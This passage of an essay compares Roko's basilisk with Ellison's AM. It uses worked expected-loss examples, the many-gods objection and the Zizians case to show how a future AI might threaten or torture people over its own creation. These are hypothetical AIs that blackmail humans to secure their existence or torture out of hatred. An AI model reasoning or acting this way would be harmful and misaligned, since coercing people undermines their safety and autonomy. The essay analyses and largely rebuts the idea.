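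Knowing about the AI in advance is dangerous only in Roko's argument. His AI can't threaten people who have no idea how it works, and Roko thought it would especially target those who had considered his argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its reasoning in their heads. This supposedly made the argument an information hazard. AM would torture people who had never heard of it, so reading about it adds no danger and might even help, since people who foresee such a machine can decide not to build it.

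The last difference is whether the makers got the machine they wanted. Roko argued that the Singularity Institute could build exactly the AI it wanted, one that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and still create a hell for some of its own supporters. AM's builders wanted a computer to run a war and got one that killed nearly everybody. The institute already feared that a badly designed AI would destroy humanity, and hoped to build a Friendly one first. If Roko's post had described an AI like AM, it would have repeated the institute's own warning instead of criticising CEV.

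### The worked example with AM

In the earlier example, a donor loses 10 by giving and 100,000 if the machine tortures her, and she estimates a 0.001 chance of torture if she refuses. The machine loses 1 by torturing one person. If the machine is AM and values each torture at 5 for its own sake, it has a net gain of 4 each time, whatever the victim did beforehand.

Suppose also that the donor's help would raise the chance of such a machine from 0.001 to 0.002. If she helps, she expects to lose 10 + 0.002 × 100,000 = 210. If she refuses, she expects to lose 0.001 × 100,000 = 100.

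| What the donor does | Expected loss with Roko's AI | Expected loss with AM |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | 10 | 210 |
| Refuses, but might yield to threats | 100 | 100 |
| Refuses, and the machine can predict that she ignores all threats | 0 | 100 |

The threat from Roko's AI gives a potential donor a reason to fund AI development, whereas the risk of creating AM is a reason not to. Her best defence against Roko's AI is a firm policy of ignoring threats, but that wouldn't protect her from AM, which isn't trying to influence her.

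No single donor could double the chance of a machine like this, but the advice doesn't depend on that. If her gift made no difference to AM's chances, she would still lose 110 by giving and 100 by refusing. Giving makes sense only if it lowers the chance of AM by more than 0.0001, from 0.001 to less than 0.0009.

The comparison has some basis. The donors in Roko's post gave money to reduce existential risk, and AM, a war computer that hates everyone, is an existential risk. Someone who feared AM might give to the same institute as someone who feared the basilisk. But the person who feared AM would be trying to prevent the machine rather than please it, and she would want to give whether or not anybody had threatened her.

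### AM as a rival god

RationalWiki argues against obeying the basilisk just in case, drawing on an old debate about Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, gives the four possible outcomes of Pascal's wager. If God exists, Christians get eternal bliss and everyone else gets eternal fire. If God does not exist, Christians have wasted many hours on prayers and services, and everyone else has had that time free. Because heaven and hell last forever, even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite reward outweighs any amount of lost time.

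The usual answer to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection, which holds that other possible gods would punish the conduct the wager recommends. Several religions promise bliss to their own believers and punishment to everyone else. RationalWiki adds the possibility of a god who punishes people for feigning belief in the hope of a reward.

They then cast AM as the rival god. They argue that a future AI could as easily resemble AM as the basilisk. If it resembled AM, you would do better to try to stop AI development altogether, and giving in to the basilisk would only make AM angrier. They expect transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform the human condition, to get "their own special circle of hell".

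Ellison's AM never treats people worse for having helped to build it. This weakens the objection, because an AI that punishes everybody does not cancel out one that punishes only people who didn't help. Suppose the donor assigns Roko's AI and AM a probability of 0.001 each. If her gift has no effect on AM's probability, AM adds 100 to her expected loss whatever she does. Her expected loss is then 110 if she gives and 200 if she refuses, so she should still pay Roko's AI. If her gift doubles AM's probability, her expected loss is 210 if she gives and 200 if she refuses, so she does slightly better to keep her money.

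An AI that singled out its helpers for punishment would make a much better rival god than AM, and some appear in fiction. In a short story by Roth (2022) in *Roko's Wager*, the basilisk takes revenge on the people who aided it because they brought it into a "world of boredom and pain", which is close to AM's own complaint. In the role-playing book *Night Horrors: Enemy Action*, the character who proposes a resentful basilisk secretly plans to use it to torture its creators and spare its opponents.

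If the donor thought an AI that punishes helpers was exactly as likely as Roko's, which punishes refusers, the two threats would cancel and only the cost of giving would remain. To justify giving, she would have to believe that Roko's AI is more likely by a margin of more than 0.0001. The size of the margin matters because, according to RationalWiki, the punishment in Roko's post doesn't appear to be infinite, and avoiding it costs much more than going to church.

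AM is a fair fictional counterexample to the claim that an AI would probably favour the people who helped it, since it would presumably prefer existing to not existing. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an opposing AI was just as reasonable to postulate as Roko's. Nobody has a good way to estimate which is more likely, and anyone's guesses would be far too rough to support a margin of 0.0001.

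This uncertainty affects the AI too. If people can't tell what a future machine would want from them, its threats are unlikely to change what they do, and a machine that can predict this gains little by punishing them. The many-gods objection is therefore stronger against the basilisk than against Pascal's wager. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger blames the popular comparison with the wager partly on a temptation to round off strange ideas "to the nearest religious trope". He is right that Roko was not urging anyone to obey, but Roko did assume that the threat would bring in donations, and the objection makes that doubtful.

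RationalWiki also applies the argument to the basilisk itself. The AI couldn't prove it wasn't inside a simulation run by a more powerful AI, which might be waiting to see whether the basilisk tortured anyone.

Roko seems to have come to accept the objection. According to RationalWiki, which cites a tweet, he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and argued that the many-gods objection refutes both.

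### What the comparison gets right

The two machines may be very much alike for the victim. By the time Roko's AI tortures a copy of a donor, the copy can't go back and give more, and an apology would be useless. The AI wants nothing further from it, just as AM wants nothing from Ted. Unless the AI explained itself, the copy couldn't tell whether the AI was torturing it for the sake of an incentive or out of hatred.

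People who take the basilisk for a vengeful machine are right that a punishment that comes too late to change anything looks like revenge. The LessWrong commenters started from the same problem but concluded that a machine with no desire for revenge would not bother to punish anyone. People who picture AM keep the punishment and give the machine a vengeful motive to explain it.

The worked example shows how much the motive matters. For an AI that gave the victim's pain full weight, threats had to work more than 99.9% of the time to be worthwhile, but for one that ignored the pain, they had to work only about 2% of the time. If the AI that ignored the pain also gained 0.5 from each torture, half of what it loses by carrying it out, threats would have to work only about 1% of the time. An AI that gained more than 1 would torture people even if threats never worked, and AM gains 5 in the example.

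People who picture the basilisk as cruel misunderstand Roko's AI, which he imagined as benevolent. But a cruel or indifferent machine would be more likely than a benevolent one to carry out the punishment he feared.

Thinking of AM can also bring people closer to Roko's conclusion than many journalists have come. In the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, Beam (2025) describes an AI that will "dedicate itself to torturing" people who didn't help create it, and infers that engineers should drop everything and build it now. Like the retellings Bensinger corrected, this turns Roko's warning into a call to build the AI. Hardly anyone would make that mistake about AM, since the obvious response to AM is not to build it.

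Roko's own remedy was to give an AI a goal that could not lead it to use "negative incentives". This would not have stopped AM, because AM isn't trying to give its captives an incentive to do anything.

### Hostile versions of the basilisk

Yudkowsky did not think the danger depended on the AI's good intentions. He later called the part of Roko's post about CEV "a red herring". In his angry first reply, he already feared giving superintelligences a motive to do "extremely evil things in an attempt to blackmail us".

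Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user quoted on RationalWiki, invented a deliberately silly example in which an evil AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a New Yorker called Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. The example shows that an AI can be as nasty as AM and still make the kind of threat Roko described, which the target can avert by doing what the AI wants.

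A machine that both hated people and wanted their help would be harder to deal with than either AM or Roko's AI. Suppose it gains 4 from each torture, as AM does, and 50 from each donation, as Roko's AI does. It would have reason to spare people who gave, since one donation is worth more to it than one torture. But ignoring its threats would no longer protect anyone, because it would gain from torturing those who refused.

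The donor's main doubt would then be whether the machine would keep its promise. Once it had her money, it could gain another 4 by torturing her anyway, and the AM of the 1995 game cheats its captives in much the same way. If her gift did not affect the machine's chances of existing, she would need to be only 10% sure of being spared for giving to make sense. If her gift doubled those chances, she would need to be 55% sure. The best reply to this machine is the many-gods objection, since she has no more reason to expect this machine than one that punishes people for helping.

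Ziz LaSota is a blogger who was once active in the community around LessWrong. Prosecutors have linked her followers to several killings, though she had not been charged with carrying out any of them when Beam wrote about the group in 2025. He reports that she could not stop thinking about the basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe "if I persisted in trying to save the world".

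The torturers sound like AM, but the fear is of a different kind because the word "if" makes the torture conditional. LaSota thought she could avoid it by giving up, whereas AM's captives have nothing they could give up to avoid theirs. The AIs also need not hate anyone. On LessWrong, "unfriendly" means only that nobody has shown that an AI will preserve human values, so it covers machines that are indifferent to people. An indifferent machine could still want to scare off somebody who might prevent its creation. The sentence does not give the AIs' motive, which might simply be revenge on an enemy, but the condition makes the threat look more like blackmail.

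LaSota's reported views on threats fit this reading. According to *The Zizians*, by a hostile critic who writes as Apollo Mojave, she wrote of "suffering from Basilisks" for a long time, and her group believed that it is never right to surrender. They reasoned that giving in invites coercion and that fighting bitterly deters it. Mojave objects that they ignored differences in power, since refusing to surrender doesn't protect people who are too weak to harm the other side. The policy makes sense only against someone who threatens you to get something and might give up if you resist, so it would be hopeless against AM.

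Roko's AI and LaSota's coalition also want opposite things. The AI punishes people who do too little to save the world, while the coalition punishes people who keep trying. LaSota removed any disagreement among the unfriendly AIs by including them all, but a Friendly AI like Roko's would still oppose them. Someone who found both threats equally likely and equally terrible would have no reason to obey either.
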